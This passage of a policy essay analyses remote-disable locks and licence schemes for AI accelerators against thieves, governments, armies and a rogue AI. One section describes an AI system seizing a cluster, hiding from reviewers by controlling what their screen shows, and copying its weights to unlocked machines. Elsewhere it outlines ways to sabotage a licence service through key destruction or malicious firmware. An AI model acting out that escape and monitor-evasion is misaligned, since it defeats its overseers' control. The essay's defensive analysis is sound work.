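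Remote disabling can deter thieves only if they know about it before they steal. Thieves may have taken the trailer of sand that Rogelberg describes because it carried Nvidia's branding, and they left the sand. A lock they had never heard of would not have stopped them, because they could act only on what they expected to find inside. Freight companies could print a warning on the crates, but that would also show thieves which crates hold accelerators. It would be safer to make sure dealers and their customers know that stolen chips can be disabled, so that the lower prices they offer discourage theft.

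### Host governments and the Gulf clusters

Nationalisation is a more serious prospect now that American accelerators are going abroad in large numbers. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the export of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42, an Emirati state-run AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. According to Just Security, that was enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years.

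The approval came with security and reporting requirements. On 14 July 2026, Commerce moved the United Arab Emirates into the same export category as long-standing NATO allies, so G42 can now buy millions of chips without those requirements. If usage licences had existed, the requirements would have been an obvious place to include one.

In much of this trade, it is hard to say who would be seizing chips from whom. If G42 owns the chips, the Emirati government already controls them, and an American lock would restrict a customer rather than someone who had seized them. If an American cloud company owns them, a takeover would be a seizure in the ordinary sense. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American investors, in which case a takeover of its clusters would also be a seizure.

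A government trying to build an AI industry wants working chips, so a lock should help deter it from seizing them. But it already has a reason not to seize foreign-owned clusters. Suppose it hosts 35,000 accelerators and expects to buy another 100,000 a year for three years. If it seized the 35,000, it would gain those chips but probably lose the 300,000 it planned to buy, even if none of them had a lock.

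The lock matters more when a government thinks it will never receive another shipment of chips, as it may if it has quarrelled with the United States or expects new sanctions. Such a government would also spend more on unlocking the chips already in its territory, because they would be the last it expected to get.

A government might also seize a cluster to trade for sanctions relief or frozen money, and a locked one would serve nearly as well.

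### An AI system in control of a cluster

An AI system that took over a cluster through the network would have no use for spare parts and would gain nothing from the owner's loss, so only working chips would be of value to it. It could also read about the lock in the manufacturer's documents. In those respects it fits the fourth premise better than any human captor.

People disagree about how such a takeover might happen. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research and development of their successors. People would then supervise very little of the work, which raises the risk that nobody controls the result. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, disagree with much of that essay's case for deterrence but share this concern. They point out that an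 advanced AI system might find ways to escape control, unlike nuclear weapons, which cannot launch themselves.

Deterrence would probably fail against an AI system already running on the cluster. Such a system may risk very little by trying to seize the chips, whereas an army risks soldiers and a thief risks prison, so even a small chance of keeping them would be worth taking. If being discovered means losing the next licence, the system also has a reason to hide. The lock would then have to deny the system use of the chips, without any help from location checks or tamper-responding enclosures.

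The remaining issues are how long licences last and who holds the signing keys. To stop the system from renewing its own licences, a key-holder could keep the signing device offline and have someone carry the licences in on a storage device. The licences would be easy to carry because they are small files. At a kilobyte each, a day's supply for 10,000 accelerators would be 10 megabytes.

An offline key is only useful if the people who approve renewals look at what the cluster is doing. If one person reviews it each day and has a 20% chance of noticing a takeover, the takeover lasts five days on average. With three reviewers who judge independently, it lasts about two. But if all three look at the same screen, and the AI system controls what appears on it, the second and third reviewers add almost nothing. The reviewers would need separate evidence, such as the building's electricity use or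 the traffic leaving it, measured by equipment that is not on the network.

Licences add little where the owner's engineers can cut the power. They add most when the system has spread to many places, because the key-holder can refuse renewals to every site at once. Sending engineers to 20 data centres in eight countries could take days and requires cooperation at each one. Licences also expire even if everyone is too confused or divided to decide anything.

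Remote disabling and tamper-resistant chips do not confine an AI system that can copy its weights elsewhere. Since no AI accelerator on the market in 2026 has a usage licence, a system that lost one locked cluster could move to any unlocked machines it could reach. Locks would contain it only if most large clusters had them.

### Armies that come for something else

A lock on the chips might influence smaller decisions within a war, though it will not deter an army from invading for territory. If commanders believe the chips will stop working within a day, they have less reason to send a special force to take a site intact, as Japan did at Pladjoe, or to bring engineers to run it. They also have less reason to tell their artillery to spare the building.

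### Capture and destruction

All the attacks on data centres in 2026 were attempts to destroy them. In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that the strikes damaged the buildings, cut their power and set off fire-suppression systems that caused water damage. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not recover the data held only at two of the sites, although most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or other copies. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again.

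In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating cities. The sites also housed Yandex's supercomputers, which use Nvidia A100s that Russia cannot easily replace. A few days later, Ukraine hit another data centre, which the bank Sberbank was still building.

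None of these attackers tried to keep the hardware, and none could have done so without troops on the ground. They gained only from the owner's loss, so locks on the chips would have made no difference. Data centres are unusually exposed to this kind of attack because they are large, cannot move and take years to replace, which gives attackers a clear advantage.

A harder case is an attacker who could either capture a data centre or destroy it. Using the terms from the first section, capture is worth

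*pU* + (1 − *p*)*S* + *L* − *C*

and destruction is worth

*L* − *D*

where *D* is the cost of destroying the site. Suppose that a working cluster is worth $1 billion to the attacker and the locked parts $100 million, and that capture costs $400 million and destruction $20 million. The lock cuts the chance of getting the chips to work from 100% to 5%.

| | Value of capture | Value of destruction | What the attacker does |
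|---|---|---|---|
| Gains $200 million from the owner's loss, no lock | $800 million | $180 million | Captures it |
| Gains $200 million from the owner's loss, lock | −$55 million | $180 million | Destroys it |
| Gains nothing from the owner's loss, no lock | $600 million | −$20 million | Captures it |
| Gains nothing from the owner's loss, lock | −$255 million | −$20 million | Leaves it alone |

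So the same lock that protects a data centre from an attacker who only wants the chips may lead an enemy to destroy it, which could leave the owner worse off. The earlier owner of a $1 billion cluster has a 40% chance of recovering it after capture and expects $200 million of harm from the enemy's use. Capture without a lock therefore costs the owner $800 million on average, while destruction costs the full $1 billion.

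The argument has limits. The lock removes the enemy's better option but adds no new reason to attack, because destruction is worth $180 million to the enemy with or without the lock. An army that has already overrun the site has spent the resources needed to capture it and has little reason to blow up the building, especially if it hopes to ransom the machines. In that situation, the lock saves the owner $200 million.

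The danger therefore seems greatest just behind a front line, where an enemy could plausibly reach the site. Capture is already unlikely for a data centre a thousand miles from any hostile army, and hardware locks do not change its risk from missiles.

Protecting against destruction requires different and costly defences: backups in other regions, air defence, and building somewhere safer. An article in Just Security estimates the war's effect on a data centre in the Emirates by assuming a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost a year. Together these probably push returns below those in the United States. Insuring $3 billion of accelerators at that rate would cost $15 million a year, so four years of premiums would pay for a $600 lock on every chip. An owner in the Gulf who can afford only the insurance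 or the locks should probably buy the insurance.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some argue that rivals should be able to sabotage each other's AI projects. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it could produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The state would start by covertly degrading training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. They hope that if every state knows this, none will try to race ahead.

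Wildeford and Delaney break the argument into steps: superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, China would rather risk war than be dominated, and the United States would rather slow down than fight. They doubt most of these. A country could approach superintelligence gradually, with no single moment that justifies an attack. Its rivals may not see what it is doing, and it could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere. A threat to bomb an American data centre is also hard to believe, because carrying it out might start a nuclear war.

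AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises the problem of visibility. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* examines what the proposal would need to work as deterrence, and compares it with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an AI moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Such a scheme assumes that states can detect dangerous progress and that stopping it in one place stops it altogether.

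Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with nuclear weapons misleads the critics, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state sabotages a project because the project threatens it, so the state does not need to survive a first strike or prove who attacked whom. They also think that frontier projects are easy targets, since the data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide underground.

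Locks on accelerators would do little to protect a project from sabotage, and a licence service might even give saboteurs another target, but the locks would make it harder to take a rival's technology. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China could stay competitive by stealing American models, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Locked chips and encrypted weights would both reduce that hope. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

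These arguments extend the problem in the table above, that blocking milder attacks leaves only violent ones, from a single site to a whole rivalry. But they hold only if the rival is desperate enough to go to war over AI and had been relying on theft, which for now is a guess about how governments would behave. Chip locks would also play only a minor part, because a state that wants a rival's model would rather copy the weights over a network than capture the building.

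Remote disabling could in principle replace some violent attacks. If two rivals agreed that each could suspend the other's largest clusters, a state alarmed by a training run could stop it without killing anyone and let it resume after talks. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to have a series of escalating steps, and a reversible shutdown would be useful as one of the milder ones.

Remote disabling would be a weak deterrent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. A shutdown that the other side can reverse does less damage than sabotage, so the racing state has even less to fear from it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can be worthwhile even if it only slows a race or steers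 it away from the riskiest methods, and a temporary shutdown might well do that.

### What the captor knows and believes

A lock can deter only a captor who believes in it, but the belief need not be complete. Setting the value of capture to zero gives the chance of success at which an attacker is indifferent:

*p*\* = (*C* − *S* − *L*) / (*U* − *S*)

If the attacker gains nothing from the owner's loss, the earlier figures give a *p*\* of one-third. An attacker who thinks the chance of unlocking the cluster is lower than that will not attack, so the owner does not have to convince anyone that the lock is unbreakable.

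Some attackers would take the hardware even if they were certain it would be disabled. If a gang could take the same hardware for $50 million, the $100 million it would get for parts would make the theft profitable, and *p*\* would be negative. It would also be negative for an enemy who gains enough from the owner's loss.

An owner could keep the lock secret so that nobody can study it before a seizure. Captors would then lose time discovering it, as the thieves did with the harvesters in Chechnya, but a lock they didn't know about wouldn't deter them. Publishing the design could deter them and would let independent experts look for flaws while the manufacturer can still fix them, but it would also let captors prepare. Secrecy probably wouldn't last long for a widely sold chip anyway, since captors can learn about it by buying a few.

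A compromise would be to announce the locks without revealing which clusters have them. Hendrycks and Khoja defend such ambiguity in general. They argue that the United States has hinted it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has wanted to find out exactly how severe an attack would provoke that response. Ambiguity works less well for chips. If captors cannot tell locked clusters from unlocked ones, and a lock leaves a 5% chance of success, at least 70% of clusters must have locks before the average chance of success falls to one-third. A captor who guesses wrong also wastes only one raid, a much smaller penalty than nuclear war.

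A public break would immediately change attackers' beliefs about whether they could unlock captured chips. Suppose someone demonstrates a class break at a conference and attackers raise their estimate of the chance of success from 5% to 90%. For an attacker who only wants the chips, the value of capturing the cluster in the table rises from −$255 million to $510 million. Every other cluster with that model of chip also becomes more valuable to capture that day. If the flaw is in firmware, the manufacturer can repair the chips that are still in their owners' hands, so attackers have a reason to move before it does. If the flaw is in the silicon, as with the Xbox One, the locks on those chips will never again deter an attacker who knows about it.

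A state laboratory that found a way to break the lock would keep it secret, so other captors would still believe the lock worked. The owner would believe this too, and might put a cluster somewhere it would have considered too risky for hardware without a lock.

If the manufacturer is the first to find an unfixable flaw, it has to decide whether to tell owners. Keeping the flaw secret would preserve deterrence until someone else found it. Owners would want a warning so that they could add guards or move the machines, but a warning sent to thousands of owners would soon reach potential attackers too.

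## The power to disable as a danger in itself

Locking accelerators makes sense only if the lock does not create a greater danger than the seizures it prevents. Anyone who can disable seized chips can also disable chips their owners still have. An enemy might attack the licensing system, or a key-holder might use it to threaten customers, and buyers who fear either could choose other chips.

### The attack on Viasat's modems

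In February 2022 an attacker used a company's own management system to disable tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The modems connected homes and businesses to KA-SAT, a satellite that belongs to the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attacker got in through a badly configured VPN, a system that lets staff log in remotely, and reached the part of the network that controls the modems. The attacker then sent legitimate management commands to many of them at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, which left them unable to connect. Large numbers dropped off the network within about 45 minutes.

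A Viasat executive later said that the attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the 110,000 to 120,000 modems on the network, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. After several failed logins, the attacker found a password that worked. The attacker also flooded Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, which kept disconnected modems from reconnecting.

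The European Union blamed Russia for the cyberattack in a declaration reproduced on a Norwegian government page, Utenriksdepartementet's *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022). The attack came an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine. Valentino reports in the magazine Aerospace America that it also cut off, perhaps by accident, remote control of a fifth of the wind turbines that the company Enercon operated in Germany.

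Experts agree that the attacker entered through a VPN, which a contractor in Italy reportedly ran, and moved from there to the network that managed the modems. They disagree about some other details. One academic told Valentino that there was no evidence for the flood of traffic, though Viasat's executive described it more fully the following year.

A factory reset would have repaired the modems, but Viasat often found it quicker to send new ones and shipped nearly 30,000. Replacing 30,000 accelerators would cost $900 million at $30,000 each, and the manufacturer might not have them in stock.

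### How one attack could stop every chip

Viasat's attacker had to send commands to the modems, whereas someone attacking a licence service would only have to block the licences, because fail-closed chips stop working without them.

Suppose 100 owners each run 10,000 accelerators, and an attacker would have to spend $5 million to shut down each owner's site. Shutting them all down would cost $500 million. But if every chip gets its licences from the same service, and breaking into that service costs $50 million, the attacker can stop all million chips for a tenth of the price. At a rent of $2 an hour per chip, the owners would lose $48 million a day.

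When 100 sites depend on one shared service, a single failure can stop them all. Average losses don't show this danger. If each site separately has a 2% chance of a shutdown each year, about two shut down in a typical year, and their customers can rent chips elsewhere. If the shared service has the same 2% chance of failing, the average is still two sites a year, but all 100 stop together in about one year out of 50, and their customers can't rent chips elsewhere.

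| What the attacker does | Effect on the chips | How owners recover |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the licence service | They stop as their licences run out | Restore the service or deliver licences by hand |
| Destroys every copy of the signing key | They stop as their licences run out | Find a surviving backup, or switch to another key if the chips allow it |
| Steals a key that signs stop commands | They stop when the command arrives | Send a signed restart, if the design has one |
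| Sends out false firmware with a genuine signature | They stop after installing it | Install corrected firmware, unless the false version prevents this |

A stolen licence key is of little use for sabotage, because it can only create permissions. A thief could use it to unlock captured chips but not to stop anyone else's. This is a good reason to prefer licences to signed stop commands.

Destroying the key would do more damage. Petrie's design for new chips builds the public key permanently into the circuits so that nobody can tamper with it, but this also prevents owners from switching to a new key. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Extra copies make the key harder to destroy but easier to steal. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of reaching each copy, going from one copy to three cuts the chance of losing them all from 10% to 0.1%, but raises the chance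 that at least one is stolen from 10% to 27%. The encryption then has to stop the thief from using the stolen copy.

An attacker could spread false firmware through an update system meant to improve security. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. This would fix flaws quickly, but it would also force owners to install a false update if the attacker had the right signatures. Rollback protection could then make recovery impossible. If the false update raised the minimum version number to the highest possible value, the chip would reject every later genuine update.

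A lock that is hard to remove can still be easy to trigger. Petrie points out that a captor would have to get past most of the thousands of licence-checking circuits in his chip design, because a fault in any part of the chip makes its results unreliable. For the same reason, a saboteur in the factory would need to corrupt only a few of those circuits. Petrie recommends checking the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

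Some protections against tampering are themselves dangerous. One option in the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) is a chip that destroys itself when its power runs out, so that a captor cannot disarm it by removing the battery. An enemy could then destroy a whole cluster by cutting its electricity until the batteries ran out.

Longer licences would give owners more time to repair the service after an attack, but would also leave a captor more computation after a seizure.

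### Weaponized interdependence

The key-holder might also use the lock to threaten customers. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a government can turn an ordinary commercial network into a means of coercion. Large networks tend to develop hubs, a few points with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch others, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut them off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

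A state with authority over the hub can use it against others only if its own laws and institutions allow it. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies could watch and cut off users of the messaging system that banks use for international payments, but that on the internet the United States could only watch, because it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off. They contrast their view with that of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected networks to have several hubs and dependence to be mutual.

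Kellerman applies the theory to AI chips. He cites estimates that Nvidia has 70–95% of the market for AI chip design, which makes the United States a hub even though most of the manufacturing happens elsewhere. The United States could use location reports to track chips and remote disabling to cut customers off. He thinks that in wartime the American government could plausibly order companies to disable chips abroad.

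In 2020 the United States blocked chip supplies to the Chinese company Huawei by threatening to cut off Taiwanese and South Korean companies from American software and equipment if they kept supplying it. An export ban like this stops new deliveries but leaves existing chips working. If a country has 500,000 accelerators and buys 100,000 a year, a ban leaves it with 17% fewer than it expected after one year. If the chips need monthly licences, the country could lose all 500,000 within a month if the licences aren't renewed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts this continuing control as an advantage over checks at the point of sale, but a customer would see it as a risk.

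The key-holder's power would last only as long as customers lacked alternatives. Kellerman expects American leverage to disappear if China develops chips as good as Nvidia's. Customers may also be able to retaliate. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell observes that other powers now have their own chokepoints. For instance, the Dutch government could restrict access to the ASML machines that make American chips possible.

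### The F-35 and the Polish trains

Some American allies already worry that they need American permission to use weapons they have bought. In 2025 there were rumours that the United States could remotely switch off the F-35, a fighter jet that many of them fly. Kellerman reports that no such switch exists. But he quotes an essay by Farrell and Newman in which a former American defence official says that the jet needs constant maintenance, software updates, and intelligence for mapping and targeting, all of which the United States can block. In *The Enshittification of American Power*, Farrell compares such equipment to an online platform, whose owner can treat users worse once they find it hard to leave.

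An accelerator needs much less outside support than an F-35, so a foreign owner of Nvidia chips is currently more independent than an air force that flies the jet. A usage licence controlled from the United States would end that independence. Governments also change their minds about whom to cut off. The Starlink whitelist disconnected Russian troops in February 2026, and by October the United States had restricted Ukraine's connections.

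Manufacturers may have commercial reasons to misuse a lock. In 2022 several trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after a rival workshop, SPS, had serviced them. SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who reported at a conference in Hamburg in December 2023 that the trains' software contained hidden locks. Some versions of the software disabled a train after it had stood for several days at the coordinates of a competitor's workshop. The researchers also found an undocumented way to unlock some trains by pressing buttons in the driver's cab.

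Newag denied installing any such locks, suggested that someone else might have altered the software, and sued SPS and the researchers. The researchers reported similar code in trains from several railway operators, which makes tampering by a single workshop less likely but does not prove who wrote the code.

The trains seemed to have broken down, and only an expensive investigation suggested otherwise. The owner of a locked accelerator could also struggle to tell deliberate disabling from a fault, particularly if the key-holder could stop chips one at a time and blame a malfunction.

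### China's accusation against Nvidia

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful accelerator that the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. According to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. In the quoted statement, the regulator did not name the experts or give technical evidence.

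Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches within days. The company compared them to the Clipper chip, an American government project of the 1990s that would have let officials listen to encrypted calls. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned it. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in denying the accusation, but nobody has published evidence that the H20 contains a remote switch. The suspicion was still understandable, since American lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act less than three months earlier.

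Chinese purchases of the H20 collapsed in 2025, but the collapse began before the accusation. Nvidia's financial reports show $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April. The United States then began to require an export licence, and Nvidia sold none to customers in China in the following quarter. In July the American government said it would grant licences, but sales came to only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

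The accusation may be one reason sales did not recover, but there were others. Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and wanted them to use Chinese chips. Nvidia's finance chief blamed geopolitical problems and stronger competition. Chinese buyers were also still paying for hundreds of thousands of other Nvidia chips smuggled into the country, which suggests that fear of a back door was not the main cause.

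A real lock might drive away more buyers than an unproven accusation did. If a manufacturer sold a million accelerators a year abroad at $30,000 each and the lock reduced those sales by 5%, it would lose $1.5 billion in sales a year. Thefts of data-centre equipment come to roughly $240 million a year at the rate estimated for June to October 2026, so preventing theft would not by itself make up for the lost sales. The benefit would also go to the owners rather than the manufacturer.

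Few buyers could switch suppliers quickly. The European Union wants to make 20% of the world's chips by 2030, but Kellerman cites a forecast of 11.7%, which counts all kinds of chip, not just accelerators. Buyers who distrust locked accelerators might first keep their old ones, which have no locks, for longer.

### Three of five key-holders

Sharing control of the licences would make them harder to abuse. Suppose that five key-holders in different countries each have a signing key, and that a chip renews its licence only if three of them sign. In general, if a renewal needs *k* signatures out of *n*, any *k* key-holders can keep the chips running, and any

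*n* − *k* + 1

can stop them by refusing. With three of five, both numbers are three.

If an enemy has a 10% chance of capturing any one key in a year, and the chances are independent, the probability of capturing at least three is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

compared with 10% for a single key-holder. The improvement would be much smaller if all five used the same software, because one flaw could expose every key.

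An enemy that captures two keys cannot renew licences by itself, and if it refuses to sign, the other three key-holders can still keep the chips running. But the enemy then needs only one more key, and its chance of getting one within a year is 27%. All three remaining key-holders must also sign every renewal. If each is unavailable on 5% of days, the chance that a renewal fails on a given day rises from about 0.1% to 14%.

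The key-holders should therefore replace the captured keys as soon as possible. Petrie and colleagues would allow an update to change the list of signers if enough existing signers approved it. A chip with its public keys built permanently into its circuits could not accept the change.

If three of the five key-holders refuse to sign, the chips stop when their current licences run out, and the other two cannot prevent it. This happens whether the three refuse because an army has captured the data centre or because they want a trade concession from its owner.

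The number of signatures also affects how quickly the key-holders can respond to a seizure. Suppose each key-holder takes two days on average to confirm the news and refuse, and is equally likely to decide in any hour. The average wait for *r* refusals out of five is then 2 × (1/5 + 1/4 + …) days, with *r* terms in the brackets.

| Signatures needed to renew | Keys an enemy must capture to renew alone | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Average wait for enough refusals |
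|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.6 days |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.6 days |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.6 days |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 22 hours |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 10 hours |

The captor can also keep using the chips until the last licence expires. Requiring all five signatures allows the fastest response to a seizure, but it leaves the chips most vulnerable to sabotage, since an enemy can stop every chip by destroying one key.

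Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider the opposite arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough to keep a chip running. Those states would all have to agree before anyone could disable a chip, which protects customers well. But if one of them seized a data centre, it could sign licences for the chips itself. The same problem arises if each country's government licenses the chips on its own territory, because a government that nationalised a data centre would already hold the key for signing licences.

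Aarne and Petrie also propose that all the major states would have to approve a new rule, but a majority, or even one of them, could extend the existing firmware's permission to run. No single state could then impose a restriction or stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Preventing such a shutdown matters most if a state has secretly found a way round the lock on its own chips, because it could otherwise disable only its rivals' chips by refusing to sign. With only three states, however, a majority rule would let two of them make demands of the third.

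Some states might want a veto as a bargaining tool. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country that had fallen behind in AI could use one to make the leading countries slow down or share their technology. The leading countries would regard this as coercion, so they may never agree to the veto.

### Designs that outsiders can check

Sharing the keys does not help if the manufacturer has hidden another way to stop the chip. Aarne and Petrie recommend a public design in which engineers from rival countries justify every choice to one another. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards and warn that a weakness in a physical protection might be even harder to spot.

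Buyers would also have to check that the finished chips match the design. If a saboteur corrupts *m* chips and inspectors examine a random share *s* of all production, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

Aarne and Petrie calculate that examining one chip in 1,000 would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 corrupted chips. Raising the chance to 95% would require examining about three chips in every 1,000. If the examination ruined them, a manufacturer that makes a million accelerators a year would lose about 3,000 chips, worth $90 million.

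Two rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and the accelerator would run only if both processors gave the same answer. Neither bloc could then secretly unlock the accelerator, but either could stop it by making its processor give a wrong answer. Petrie and colleagues suggest using three processors and requiring two to agree, which would let the accelerator keep running if one processor disagreed. Aarne and Petrie accept that duplicated parts might raise the cost of the protection from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's price.

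Open designs would slow the introduction of locks more than they would slow the response to a seizure. Chipmakers hurry to release each generation before their competitors, and a careful international review could delay a chip that loses value every month.

### Slower chips and appeals

If key-holders could slow chips down but not shut them off, they would do less harm by mistake and have less power to threaten. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) allows for either a shutdown or a severe slowdown when a chip has used up its licence. With chips running at a fifth of normal speed, a hospital could keep its most important services going, but a captor would also keep a fifth of the cluster's computing power for as long as the hardware lasted.

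Aarne and Petrie suggest a permanent minimum level of function that no key-holder could take away, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip without a licence could still do any work as part of a small cluster, or run models that the authorities had already approved. If clusters were limited to 100 chips, a captor could divide 10,000 accelerators into 100 clusters. None could train a leading model, but together they could still run existing ones for many users. Aarne and Petrie expect this minimum to be very difficult to build into early versions.

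An owner should also be able to appeal against a shutdown. But a captor who controls the owner's staff could appeal too, which makes it hard to decide whether the chips should run during the appeal. Leaving 10,000 accelerators running through a ten-day review would give a captor ten more days of use, while stopping them would cost an innocent owner $4.8 million in rent.

If ten days of a captor's use would do $20 million of harm, stopping the chips first is the better choice when the chance of a real seizure is above 19%. The key-holder could pay a deposit that goes to the owner if the shutdown was a mistake, which would also discourage shutdowns for political reasons. A cluster that supports a hospital or a power grid needs a different rule, because money paid later would not undo the harm of a mistaken shutdown.

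Owners also need a way to restart their chips after an attack on the licence service. They could keep a week's worth of emergency licences in a bank vault in another country. A captor could use these to run the chips for up to a week longer, but only after getting into the vault or persuading the bank to hand them over.

### Locks that only the owner controls

Petrie and colleagues note that anyone from the owner alone to a group of states could control the chip's rules. If each owner chose a private key when the chips arrived, neither Nvidia nor the American government could disable the chips, and an attacker who stole or destroyed one owner's key would affect only that owner. This would also remove much of Nvidia's objection to kill switches, because the company accepts remote wiping on phones when the user controls it.

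An owner-controlled lock would work well against thieves and an invading army, provided the owner kept the key outside the captured territory. The owner could also act quickly, without having to persuade anyone else. The lock would not stop a smuggler who had bought the chips through a shell company, because the smuggler would be the registered owner. It also would not stop a government that could arrest whoever held the key.

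An owner who lost the licence key to a $1 billion cluster would be left with hardware worth only its parts, so most owners would want someone else to keep a copy. The holder of the copy could not use it to shut down the owner's chips, because a licence key can only grant permission. But the holder could use it to keep a captured cluster running, which would give the captor another person to bribe or threaten.
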